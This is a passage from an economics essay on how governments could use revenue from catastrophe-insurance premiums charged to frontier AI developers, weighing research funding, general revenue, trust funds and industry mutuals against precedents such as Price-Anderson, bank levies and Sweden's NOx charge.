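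Buterin and colleagues expect many cartels to collapse, because a member can keep its contribution and still share the proceeds. In their example, 100 people put $1,000 each into a sham project and divide what it receives. A member who holds back ends up $801 better off than one who pays. But the example assumes that the sponsor pays only a tenth of the full top-up. With full top-ups, four developers that put $1 million each into a sham project would receive $16 million and make $3 million apiece. If one held back, it would get a quarter of $9 million, or $2.25 million, so it would rather pay. In general, a member gains by holding back only if the government provides less than half the full top-up, whatever the size of the cartel. The government could therefore discourage cartels by paying less, but that would also weaken the incentive the rule is used to provide.

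Fake contributors have been a problem for Gitcoin too. Gitcoin (2022) estimates that suspected fakes shifted 6.6% of the pool in its ninth round and 2.1% in its tenth. By the fourteenth round, it was flagging 16,073 of 44,886 contributors (36%), according to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*. This was too many, since the platform estimated that about 22% were fake. A government could check the identities of five large companies much more easily, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a developer's subsidiary or largest investor counts as a separate contributor.

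Gitcoin's organisers have mostly moved away from the original rule. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight people who managed rounds, and six complained that it favoured the most popular projects. One said that donors pick projects they already know instead of judging which is best. The researchers designed a version that pays larger top-ups when support comes from people in different groups, and organisers used it, alone or blended with the original, in 32 of the next 38 rounds. As donors, five AI companies offer little variety, but a government could add some by giving independent scientists money to allocate.

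Pasquini's study agrees with the theory, as Trout says, but the theory also predicts the shortages and the swaps. Trout accepts that the rule needs more testing and some defences against collusion and fraud. None of this evidence comes from a small group of competing companies, and most of the differences between such a group and the settings studied are reasons not to use the rule there.

### Other ways to choose projects

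A public grant agency would have experts judge proposals. They could consider the public benefit directly instead of relying on developers' premiums to represent it. They could also fund work that no developer wants, such as an independent test that might show current models are more dangerous than people thought and so raise every developer's premium. Under Quadratic Financing, a project that no developer backs gets nothing. But the agency's staff would know less than the developers about the newest models, and would lose no money of their own by choosing badly.

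If the government offers prizes, it doesn't have to predict which project will succeed, because it pays only for results. Prizes suit problems with a clear test, such as finding a harmful behaviour that the organisers have planted in a model. But no judge can confirm that a method would have prevented a catastrophe, and small research groups can't always finance years of work in the hope of winning.

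The blockchain network Optimism uses a looser kind of prize, which pays for projects that have already proved useful, in amounts its members vote on. Voters can also collude in such schemes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers a version in which a project's score depends on the square roots of the votes that each person gives it. If two voters with different favourites each split their votes equally between both projects, each project scores about 41% more than if each voter had given all their votes to their own favourite.

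A levy could instead pay for an independent institute. The closest American precedent is the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund, which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to pay for studies that compare medical treatments. A health insurer that paid for such a study could not stop its competitors from using the results, and AI safety research has the same problem.

Health insurers, and employers that cover their own staff, pay the fund a yearly fee for each person they cover. The fee began at $1 and had reached $3.47 for plan years ending between October 2024 and September 2025. It rises with national health spending and does not depend on an insurer's behavior. The fund also gets a sum set by law from general revenue, which rises from about $275 million in 2020 to about $400 million in 2029. The two sources together bring in well over half a billion dollars a year,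 far less than the $5 billion in the running example.

Four-fifths of the money goes to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a non-profit body outside the government. The rest goes to the health department, mainly to spread the findings and train researchers. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, appoints nearly all of the institute's board. The law reserves seats for patients, clinicians, insurers, and makers of drugs and medical devices, and none of these groups has a majority. An AI institute could copy this arrangement, with a few seats for developers and most for independent scientists and members of the public.

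The auditors reviewed the institute's work in 2015, before most of the studies had finished, and again in 2018. Both reviews dealt more with how the institute spent its money than with whether patients became healthier. The fund is therefore good evidence that a levy on an industry can support shared research for more than a decade, but weak evidence that the research is worth the cost. AI safety research would be even harder to evaluate, because doctors can count the patients who recover, whereas everyone expects a year without a catastrophe even if the research achieves nothing.

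It seems better to give most of the money to an institute of this kind than to distribute it through Quadratic Financing. Developers' contributions could still guide a small part of the institute's budget, because a company's willingness to pay for a project is useful information even when it is a poor measure of the public's interest.

### Work that helps developers more than the public

Critics could object that developers would steer the grants towards their own products, since much safety research has commercial value. A model that follows instructions more reliably is probably safer, and it also sells better. If four developers gave equally to a reliability project that they would have paid for anyway, the government would cover three-quarters of the total cost under Quadratic Financing. Trout expects projects to need little vetting, because developers can learn from the survey behind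 the premiums which disasters to prevent. But the size of the top-up depends on how much developers give, regardless of why they give.

An independent panel could decide which projects qualify, and the government could require grant recipients to publish their results. Neither safeguard is complete. AI safety is a small field, and many people qualified to sit on a panel have worked for a developer or hope to.

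An industry's opponents and allies can also shape a research programme through the law that creates it, as happened in medical research. When Congress created the patient-outcomes institute, it barred the institute from using a fixed price for a year of healthy life to decide which treatments are cost-effective. That put one of the most useful questions for those who pay for care largely off limits. AI companies could lobby for similar limits, such as a ban on studying whether some models are too dangerous to train.

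Safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, partly to make AI systems do what users intend. The technique then helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought in money to build more powerful models. Spending premium revenue on work like this might increase the risk it was supposed to reduce.

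Trout's premium would correct for part of the effect. The fee rises with effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, so a discovery that made training more efficient would also raise the fee. But a discovery that only made the product more attractive would not change it, at least until the company spent its extra income on a larger model.

Funders could favour work with less commercial use, such as protecting models from theft or testing whether they deceive their operators. Some of this work would help developers too, but it gives them less to sell. On their own, developers would therefore tend to neglect this work, which carries the least risk of speeding up AI.

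## The case for general revenue

Even if safety research is well worth its cost, the premium need not pay for it. Congress funds much of what it values from the general budget. It could add the $5 billion a year to that budget and then decide how much of the total to spend on AI safety. The case for doing so comes from public finance, the branch of economics that studies taxes and government spending, rather than from writing about AI.

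Marron and Morris (2016), in *How Should Governments Use Revenue from Corrective Taxes?*, sort the options into four groups. A government can use the revenue from a corrective (or Pigouvian) tax to ease the burden on the people who pay it, pursue the same goal as the tax, or compensate people harmed by the taxed activity, or it can treat the money like any other revenue. They conclude that if efficiency is all that matters, the law should limit the use of the money as little as possible.

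### Why the charge and the spending need not match

The premium should equal the expected harm from a developer's models, while spending on research should depend on how much good the research does. Marron and Morris see "no natural relationship" between two such amounts. If next year's survey of experts doubled the estimated chance of a catastrophe, revenue would double to $10 billion. Research would become more valuable too, but there would not suddenly be twice as many good projects or people to work on them. And if the research succeeded, premiums would fall and so would its funding, even if continued research was needed to keep the risk low.

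Economists' usual rule for a budget is that the last dollar should do equal good in every use. If it does more good in one programme than in another, the government should move money to the better use until the difference disappears. The rule also covers the size of the budget. As Page and Zhang (2003) put it in *Distortionary, Non-Distortionary, and Distributional Properties of Environmental Taxes*, the cost of raising one more dollar should equal the benefit of what the dollar buys.

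Some invented numbers show how an earmark breaks the rule. Suppose the first dollar spent on safety research each year does $3 of good, each extra $1 billion lowers the value of the next dollar by 50 cents, and a dollar spent elsewhere in the budget does $1.50 of good.

- The government should spend $3 billion on research, because at that point the next dollar does $1.50 of good in either place.
- If the law reserves all $5 billion for research, the last $2 billion does only $2 billion of good. It would have done $3 billion of good elsewhere, so the earmark wastes $1 billion a year.
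- Now suppose four of the five developers move abroad and stop paying. Their models are as dangerous as before, but research gets only $1 billion. The missing $2 billion would have done $4 billion of good in research and does $3 billion elsewhere, which again wastes $1 billion.

In the last case, Congress could top up the research budget from other taxes, but then the earmark would no longer determine how much money research gets. Keen (2022), in *Environmental Taxation in Developing Countries*, makes the general objection that an earmark that really limits spending constrains the legislature for no good reason, while one that doesn't limit it misleads taxpayers about what their money funds.

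Marron and Morris accept earmarks in the fairly rare cases where revenue and the right level of spending rise and fall together. Fuel taxes that pay for roads come close, since people who drive more generally pay more tax and wear out more road. A compensation fund fits this exception better than research does, because the premium is supposed to equal the average annual loss. But premiums and payouts would match only over centuries, because almost every year would have no victims to compensate.

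Marron and Morris also doubt that a government should spend corrective revenue on encouraging the changes that the tax already encourages. If developers are still too careless, raising the premium would often work better than paying them to be careful. They cite a model in which a US carbon tax cut emissions 20 times as much as a comparable subsidy for energy-efficient household goods. They make an exception for gaps that the tax leaves, such as basic research, but would usually fill them through the ordinary budget. The $300 million safety project that no single developer would fund is a gap of this kind.

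That advice depends on Congress using the ordinary budget well, and I am not sure anyone should assume so.

In the example, a Congress that gave research only $100 million a year would waste about $2.1 billion, twice as much as the crude $5 billion earmark would. Legislators have little to gain from preventing a disaster that may never come, so neglect on this scale is plausible.

Voters also tend to prefer a stated purpose. Marron and Morris cite a US poll in which opposition to a carbon tax fell sharply when people heard that the money would go to renewable energy. They describe a compromise from 2010, when Congress put a tax on indoor tanning in the same law as its health reform. Politically, the tax helped pay for the reform, but legally the money is general revenue. Congress could pair a premium with a research budget in the same way and set each amount separately.

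### Using the money to cut other taxes

Most taxes do some damage beyond the money they take. A tax on wages, for example, leads some people to turn down work they would have accepted at full pay. If this damage came to 25 cents for each dollar of income tax (another invented figure), using $5 billion of premiums to cut income tax would leave the economy $1.25 billion better off.

A corrective tax can raise money without that waste, because the behaviour it discourages does more harm than good. Page and Zhang show that when the government keeps the revenue for its budget, a corrective tax does as little damage as a lump-sum tax, which is a fixed amount that nobody can reduce by acting differently. Money paid out as compensation can't replace other taxes, so this benefit is lost when the revenue goes into a compensation fund.

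Economists disagree about how large the gain is. A corrective tax raises prices, so wages buy less and some people work less, much as if income tax had gone up. Page and Zhang think environmental taxes may be among the least damaging, but the economists Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij concluded in 1997 that such taxes tend to distort more than others. US budget officials assume that a new excise tax reduces income and payroll tax receipts by about a quarter of what it raises. If premiums had the same effect, $5 billion in premiums would add only $3.75 billion to the budget. Premium revenue would also change with every survey of experts, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent tax cut.

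Economists normally treat a tax's revenue as neither a cost nor a benefit, since the government can return it or spend it usefully. People who distrust the government don't accept this, so Kotchen (2022), in *Taxing Externalities*, suggests comparing a tax's benefits with the revenue it raises. For one proposed tax on aircraft noise, the benefit was just 1.5 cents per dollar of revenue, and slightly higher running costs would have eliminated it.

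The same comparison works for the AI premium. An accurate premium would lead a developer to adopt the safety measure that costs $300 million a year and halves its risk. This would be worth $200 million to society after costs, and the developer would still pay $500 million in premiums, so the benefit would be 40 cents per dollar of revenue. If developers had no such measure and just paid, the premium would be worth only as much as the government's use of the money.

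An AI premium also differs from a carbon tax because it pays for insurance, so the government takes on a liability equal to the revenue. Trout would reply that the government was going to bear most of that liability anyway, in which case the premium does improve its finances. But if Congress spends the money on tax cuts, today's taxpayers benefit, while those paying taxes after a catastrophe have to fund the compensation. Paying down debt avoids this because it leaves the government more room to borrow when it has to pay.

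### A $50 billion fund or $50 billion less debt

Suppose the five developers pay premiums for ten years without a catastrophe, for a total of $50 billion, ignoring interest. If the law sends the money to a trust fund, the Treasury takes the cash, gives the fund $50 billion of its own securities, and borrows $50 billion less from investors. If the money goes to general revenue and Congress doesn't change other taxes or spending, the Treasury also borrows $50 billion less. The only difference is that it issues no securities to a fund.

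The table applies both options to the federal debt at the end of fiscal year 2025, using figures from the White House's *Federal Borrowing and Debt* (2026).

| | Without the premiums | $50 billion in a trust fund | $50 billion less debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed to the public | $30,167 billion | $30,117 billion | $30,117 billion |
| Owed to government accounts | $7,208 billion | $7,258 billion | $7,208 billion |
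| Total federal debt | $37,375 billion | $37,375 billion | $37,325 billion |
| Reserved for AI victims | Nothing | $50 billion | Nothing |

The government owes outsiders only the debt held by the public. The fund's securities and the interest on them cancel out in the government's overall accounts.

The two options also work alike after a catastrophe. The fund would redeem its securities for $50 billion, which the Treasury would have to raise from taxes or new borrowing. Without a fund, the Treasury would raise the same $50 billion in the same ways. Claessens, Keen and Pazarbasioglu (2010) reach the same conclusion about a levy on banks in *Financial Sector Taxation*, the International Monetary Fund's report to the G20 governments.

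A fund that bought shares or foreign bonds would be different, because it would hold claims on someone outside the government. The National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust is one of the few federal funds that may buy shares. Shares would be risky for an AI fund, because a catastrophe large enough to empty the fund might also crash the stock market.

The comparison assumes Congress would save the money either way. Congress might instead spend more or cut taxes, especially if it was aiming for a fixed deficit, and a fund would not necessarily prevent this.

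### Whether victims need the legal claim

The last row of the table gives the best argument for the fund. According to the White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a trust fund's securities are legal claims on the Treasury, much like those that investors hold, and the fund must use its income for the purposes set by law. To spend the $50 billion on something else, Congress would have to change that law openly. If the money had gone towards reducing debt, no such law would protect it, and victims might depend on Congress voting them money in the middle of an emergency.

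The claim gives victims less protection than the words "trust fund" suggest, because it belongs to the fund, which is part of the government, and not to the victims. Congress can also change a federal trust fund's terms at any time, including its purpose and how much it pays, whereas neither the trustee nor the beneficiary of a private trust can change its terms.

Victims would be better protected by a law that sets out who qualifies and orders the Treasury to pay them without another vote. Congress could pass that law with or without a fund, and the law could cover the whole $1 trillion instead of the first $50 billion. A visible fund balance might make the promise politically harder to break, but Congress could also spend the balance on something else.

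General revenue can also be defended as fair. Marron and Morris compare a corrective tax to the price in a missing market. A price normally goes to whoever bears the cost, so perhaps the premium should go to the people whom AI harms. Before a catastrophe, that means everybody, because everybody bears the risk. Spread across the US population, $5 billion comes to about $15 a person, and general revenue returns it roughly to the people exposed (though not to those in other countries). That is reasonable pay for bearing a risk, but it wouldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so general revenue is fair to them only if the indemnity is reliable.

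### What governments did with bank levies

Governments faced a similar choice after the financial crisis of 2008. Rich G20 countries had pledged support worth 25% of their annual output to banks and other financial firms. By the end of 2009 the direct cost, after repayments, was 2.8% of output. The G20's leaders asked the IMF how the industry could pay for such rescues. The IMF's report proposed a levy that would eventually vary with each institution's risk and would raise a total of 2% to 4% of a country's annual output over about ten years. The money could go into a fund for winding up failing banks or into general revenue.

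Britain chose to put the proceeds of its bank levy into general revenue. In April 2010, the chancellor wanted the money from a bank tax to go into general taxation rather than a fund that might tempt banks to collapse, according to Channel 4 News' *IMF*. The Conservatives, then in opposition, had already promised the expected £1 billion a year to tax breaks for married couples. After the election, a new government introduced a levy that it expected to raise about £2.5 billion a year to help reduce a record deficit, according to the UK government's *Government introduces bank levy*. The University of Birmingham's *Bank levy* also argues against a fund because none could be large enough.

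HM Treasury's consultation paper *Bank Levy* (2010) describes the levy as "not insurance against failure" and rules out using it to fund future rescues. This makes Britain a weaker precedent for AI, because an AI premium does buy protection. Developers would know they were indemnified wherever the money went, so keeping the premiums out of a fund would do little to reduce the temptation to take risks.

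The European Commission's *Bank Resolution Funds* (2010) instead recommends dedicated funds, kept separate from national budgets. The Commission worried that governments would divert money paid into their general budgets, and that without dedicated funds the banks would depend on taxpayers again in the next crisis. It also hoped to pool the money across countries eventually, to spread the risk and speed up decisions. The IMF's accounting assumes that a single treasury collects the levy and pays the bill. But when a bank operates in several countries, governments that share a fund have already settled some of the argument over who pays. An AI scheme run by several governments would have the same reason to set up a fund, but a purely American scheme would not.

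The EU's Single Resolution Fund now covers 21 countries and has a target size of at least 1% of insured bank deposits. Banks paid in €11.3 billion in 2023, the last year of its eight-year build-up, according to the Single Resolution Board's *2023 marks end of ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023). The fund held over €81 billion at the end of 2025, so banks will pay nothing in 2026, for the third year in a row, according to the Board's *Third year SRB will not impose Single Resolution Fund levies* (2026).

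A levy of zero gives banks no reason to take less risk. For this reason, the IMF report suggested that a country with a full fund should keep charging the levy and send the money to general revenue. In the running example, an AI fund capped at $50 billion would fill up in ten years. If the premiums then stopped, developers would get free cover, so even a government that preferred a fund would need to keep charging premiums and put the money somewhere else.

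The IMF report also recommended that a government credit line back every fund, and that the industry pay a separate fee for this into general revenue. The IMF expected the fee to be much smaller than the levy. For AI, the fee would be much larger than the levy, because after ten years the fund could pay $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss and taxpayers would have to cover the other $950 billion. If the fee for a risk should go to whoever carries it, most of the premium belongs in general revenue.

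## The case for leaving the money with the industry

If the government charges no premium, it has no revenue to save, spend or misuse. On this view, the five developers in the running example would keep their $5 billion a year and cover as much of the losses from a catastrophe as they could. The government would cover only the losses above that amount.

Supporters argue that whoever pays for accidents has the best reason to prevent them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay the claims, a stake that a government agency would not have.

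### The proposed mutual

According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, America's first mutual (customer-owned) fire insurer, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, gave its members a reason to build in brick. A post for LawAI explains why an insurer might do more than homeowners to prevent fires. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, so a homeowner who thinks only of her own house spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from protecting every house on it.

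Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist want frontier AI companies to form a mutual of this kind. It would enforce standards, pool research and organise peer reviews of incidents. They propose the reviews because courts are slow and most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The mutual would be a non-profit through which developers insured one another against catastrophes, independent enough of each member to act as a check on it. Conventional insurers would contribute expertise and a minority of the money. The government would pay for losses above the private layers. The proportions in the proposal's diagram are illustrative, so the proposal doesn't specify how many billions the industry would pay before the government did.

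In return for the backstop, the government could demand better security, more disclosure or a financial contribution. Trout and colleagues therefore allow for a premium on the top layer. The government could also share summary scores from classified tests that no private insurer could run, such as tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

Trout doubts that developers would set up such an insurer unless the law required them to insure against catastrophes. The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. A developer with a pure captive is effectively insuring itself. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, partly because competing insurers have sometimes underpriced coverage to win customers.

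Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), so they have a commercial interest in AI insurance. AIUC offers an insurance-backed security standard for AI agents and has raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026). The developers would own the mutual, but a legal duty to insure would probably create more work for a company with AIUC's expertise. The other contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

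Trout and colleagues' main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer in the nuclear power industry. US regulators require operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilise and clean up a damaged plant, and only NEIL currently provides it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This insurance covers the operators' own sites. NEIL also reinsures part of the industry's liability to the public, but the Price-Anderson Act sets the rules for compensating the public.

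### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

The table shows who would pay if an accident at one large reactor harmed the public. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | $15.0 billion ($158 million per reactor) |
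| 5% surcharge | The same operators | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | None set |

A pool of insurers sells the private cover, for an average annual premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. Operators owe the retrospective premiums only if the damage exceeds $500 million. Each operator then owes the same amount per reactor, however careful it is and whichever plant had the accident. It pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

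The act caps the operators' liability at the amount in the lower layers. Congress has committed itself to act if damage goes higher, and in 1988 it described its goal as "full and prompt compensation", but the law doesn't say where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues therefore overstate the government's commitment when they describe the top layer as the government's.

No US nuclear accident has gone beyond the first layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. They quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, although the last of the lawsuits ended only in 2003. Nobody has had to pay a retrospective premium, so the part of the act that people proposing AI schemes most want to copy is untested. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), for example, proposes an industry-run pool between compulsory private insurance and federally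 backed reinsurance.

### The early indemnity fees

The federal government used to cover large reactors and charge for it. In 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage, so the government promised the next $500 million. The fee was $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

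A reactor the size of Indian Point 2, near New York City, would have paid $96,480 a year at that rate. This would have been a fair price for $500 million of cover if the yearly chance of an accident that used all of it was about one in 5,200. But the act set the fee without an estimate of that chance.

The fee fell as the industry took over the risk. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's schedule, an operator with less than $100 million of federal cover pays $6 per 1,000 kilowatts. Congress created the retrospective premiums in 1975, and each new reactor increased the total they could raise. When the 80th large reactor got its licence in November 1982, private cover reached $560 million, the original limit on liability, and federal cover for large reactors effectively ended. Their operators now pay a flat $1,000 a year if they show through certified financial statements that they could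 pay the retrospective premiums.

Trout and colleagues say the Price-Anderson system has made the government a modest profit. Even 79 reactors the size of Indian Point 2, all paying fees at the full rate, would have brought in less than $8 million a year. The act set up no fund for the fees, so they presumably went into the Treasury's general receipts. For 25 years, victims of an accident at a large reactor would have depended on a federal promise to pay, with no money set aside for it.

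### Paying only after a loss

Retrospective premiums avoid a standing fund. Each operator keeps its money until an accident happens, so Congress has no balance to divert. The bill depends on the actual damage, so nobody has to estimate the probability of an accident to set it. That is an advantage for AI, where such estimates are poor.

The weakness is that the money may not be there when it is needed. If five AI developers each owed $158 million, the amount owed for each nuclear reactor, they would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear pool, they would have to promise about $3 billion each, which the largest companies could probably manage. A $1 trillion loss would require $200 billion from each.

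Even the nuclear promises are close to what some operators could afford. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the companies they studied could pay at most $20 million to $50 million per reactor each year. Above that, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The number of payers can also shrink, as it did when operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

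A disaster could also bankrupt the companies that are supposed to pay for it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors, and most stayed shut for years. If a frontier model killed thousands of people, governments might order similar models offline and investors might abandon the industry. Developers would then lose their income just when they had to pay. The government could make them set aside collateral beforehand, but that would bring back most of the cost of a standing fund.

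### Making developers liable for one another

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a similar scheme without a fixed cap. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The scheme is modeled on the state guaranty associations that cover claims when an insurer fails.

Riskier companies would owe larger shares under a formula that might use their computing power, the number of parameters in their models and their AI revenue. Like the old nuclear fees, this formula would do little to reward companies for being careful, because its inputs mostly measure size.

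Suppose each of the five developers could pay at most $100 billion and one of them caused $1 trillion of damage. The victims would get $500 billion instead of $100 billion, but all five companies would be ruined and half the loss would remain unpaid.

The effect on safety would be smaller than it looks. The measure that costs a developer $300 million a year and halves its 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe would save that developer only $50 million a year in expected damages, the same as under ordinary liability. The developer's four rivals would save $200 million between them, so they would have a new reason to demand the measure or help pay for it. But the five companies' total saving of $250 million is less than the cost, even though the measure is worth $500 million a year to the public.

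Sharing the bill could also make a developer less careful, since others would pay part of it. Friedman's simplest solution is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. That might destroy a company whose staff were best placed to limit the damage, so Friedman also considers making rivals pay above a fixed threshold and treating their payments as loans.

### Whether rivals would police one another

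A mutual's members would have the expertise to spot one another's mistakes. Unlike many regulators, they would also have money at stake. Friedman points out that large American law firms already insure one another through mutuals, even though they compete for clients.

AI developers may find this harder. Local monopolies built most American nuclear plants, and they lost little by helping one another. A frontier developer that explained an incident in full might show the rivals reviewing it how its next model works. A mutual with only five members would also lose a fifth of its customers if it expelled one. The members might find it easier to agree on undemanding standards.

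They could also use the standards against newcomers. If the law required every frontier developer to have catastrophe insurance and only one mutual sold it, the existing members could keep out a sixth company by refusing to cover it. Friedman thinks cooperation that genuinely promoted safety would probably survive an antitrust suit, because courts would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. The law could remove any doubt with an explicit exemption. But it should not cover decisions to exclude a competitor or set its premium, and an independent regulator would probably have to hear appeals against those decisions.

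Pricing would also be difficult. Reddy argues that nuclear insurers could model their risks because reactor designs were fairly stable and earlier incidents provided data, and that frontier AI has less of both advantages. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, since Arceneaux and colleagues, drawing on the nuclear insurers' own account, report that actuarial estimates of a catastrophic accident are impossible and that the insurers rely on judgment.

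### Victims outside the mutual

People who might be hurt by AI would have no vote in a mutual insurer owned by the developers. The insurer's methods could also conflict with their interests, because insurers discipline customers partly by refusing to pay those who break the terms of their policies. If the mutual did this after a catastrophe, the victims would have to seek compensation from a bankrupt developer.

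Price-Anderson protects victims better than this, but through legislation. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so claimants need to prove only that the radiation harmed them and how much they lost. Congress could write similar rules for an AI mutual and forbid it from denying the public's claims because of a developer's misconduct.

Those rules would not help once the money ran out. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, at more than $200 billion. The US limit for a three-reactor accident would be $47.8 billion. American property insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family with unpaid losses would have to wait for Congress.

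### The unpriced risk above the industry's layer

Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because operators pay nothing for the risk above their cap. On official estimates, the subsidy may be small. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the costliest accident considered for the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan would cause $56.8 billion of damage outside the plant, with a chance of about one in 139,000 a year. The expected loss above the $16.3 billion cap is roughly $290,000 a year, while a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its first $500 million of cover. The estimates are uncertain, and the $290,000 counts only one type of accident.

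For AI, nearly all of the risk could go without a premium. Suppose the mutual covered the first $50 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe. At a 0.1% annual chance per developer, the five members would pay it a total of $250 million a year, and the government would carry the other $4.75 billion a year of expected losses without charge. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance programme as a straight subsidy of this sort, and note evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

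The free layer would also weaken the mutual's interest in research. The $300 million project that cuts every developer's risk from 0.1% to 0.09% would save the public $500 million but the mutual only $25 million. The project would pay for itself only if the mutual covered at least the first $600 billion of each catastrophe. Members have other reasons to prevent a disaster, since one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, but it is hard to say how much they would spend for that reason.

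Financial markets might help price the top layer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn extra interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The extra interest would show how investors priced the risk, and the government could use it to set a charge. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because developers know far more about their models than investors do, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bonds. Investors must also put up the full amount in advance, so bonds could cover only a small part of a $1 trillion loss.

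A government that charged the full expected cost of its layer, by any method, would collect $4.75 billion of the original $5 billion a year and would again have to decide what to do with the money.

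## Does the use of the money change how carefully developers act?

The premium is meant to make developers careful, so any use of the revenue that weakened this effect would have a serious mark against it. In the simplest case, no use does. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety adds up two costs:

total cost = c + p × D

The developer's yearly costs are c + p × D, where c is its spending on care, p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that remains, D is the damage, and p × D is the premium. To keep the total as low as possible, the developer spends on care until another dollar lowers the premium by only a dollar. The government's plans for the money don't appear in the formula.

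In the running example, a developer that takes no extra care pays a premium of $1 billion. If it adopts the safety measure that costs $300 million and halves its risk, it pays $300 million for the measure and $500 million in premiums, or $800 million in all. It saves $200 million whether the premiums go to victims, researchers or the Treasury. *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, makes the same calculation for plantations that pollute. The crop sells for $400 a ton and the plantations keep $295 after tax, so they stop at the output where one more ton would cost them $295 to grow. They would stop there whatever the government did with the other $105.

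This reasoning assumes that the premium falls when a developer takes more care, but a fee based only on computing power would not. It also assumes that developers ignore where the money goes, which is less plausible when some of it comes back to them.

### Refunds to the developers

Suppose the government spends 30% of each developer's own premium on research that the developer would have bought anyway. The developer saves that money, so an extra dollar of expected harm costs it only 70 cents, and halving its risk saves it $350 million instead of $500 million. It would still adopt the $300 million measure, but it would turn down a $400 million measure that would bring the public a $500 million gain.

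Now suppose that 30% of every developer's premium goes into a single pool, which buys research for the five developers in equal shares. Each still gets $300 million of research a year. But if one developer halves its risk, the pool shrinks by $150 million and that developer's share by only $30 million. Its net saving is $470 million, 6% less than with no refund, so it would adopt the $400 million measure after all.

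Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that developers would have paid for all the research themselves. If a developer values a project at half its cost, the project gives it half the refund. Funding an independent institute to study questions no developer would pay to answer would give developers almost no refund. Trout wants fees to flow back to the industry through Quadratic Financing, which ties public money to what developers give to a project, not to the premiums they paid. Its effect should therefore be closer to the pool's.

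### Sweden's refunded pollution charge

Sweden has gone much further than 30%. Since 1992 it has charged large power plants and industrial boilers for emitting nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain and lung disease. The charge began at 40 kronor per kilogram. The government keeps less than 1% of the revenue for administration and returns the rest to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce. A plant with average emissions per unit of energy gets back about what it paid, a cleaner one gets back more, and a dirtier one gets back less.

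Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, calculate how much of the incentive to cut emissions remains after the refund. If the charge is t per unit and a company produces a share s of total output, it saves t × (1 − s) by emitting one unit less, because it avoids paying t but its refund falls by s × t. According to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, no owner had ever produced more than 12% of the total, so every owner faced at least 88% of the charge. Five AI developers with equal output and a full refund would each face 80% of theirs.

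The Swedish plants cut their emissions per unit of energy by 40% in about three years, and by half between 1992 and 2007, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. Some of that might have happened anyway, since Sweden had also set emission limits for individual plants in 1988. But most plants went well below their limits, which the limits alone gave them no reason to do. *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) also found that the scheme had a significant effect on the adoption of equipment for cleaning gases after combustion.

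Some plants departed from the formula's predictions. In a survey covering 1992 to 1996, energy-sector plants cut emissions slightly more than would have minimised their costs, perhaps because many were publicly owned. Chemical and food plants emitted 235 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, when emitting 100 would have minimised their costs. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that managers whose main product was not energy had more pressing concerns. AI developers might give a premium just as little attention if it were small beside their other costs.

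### Why a refund would work less well for AI

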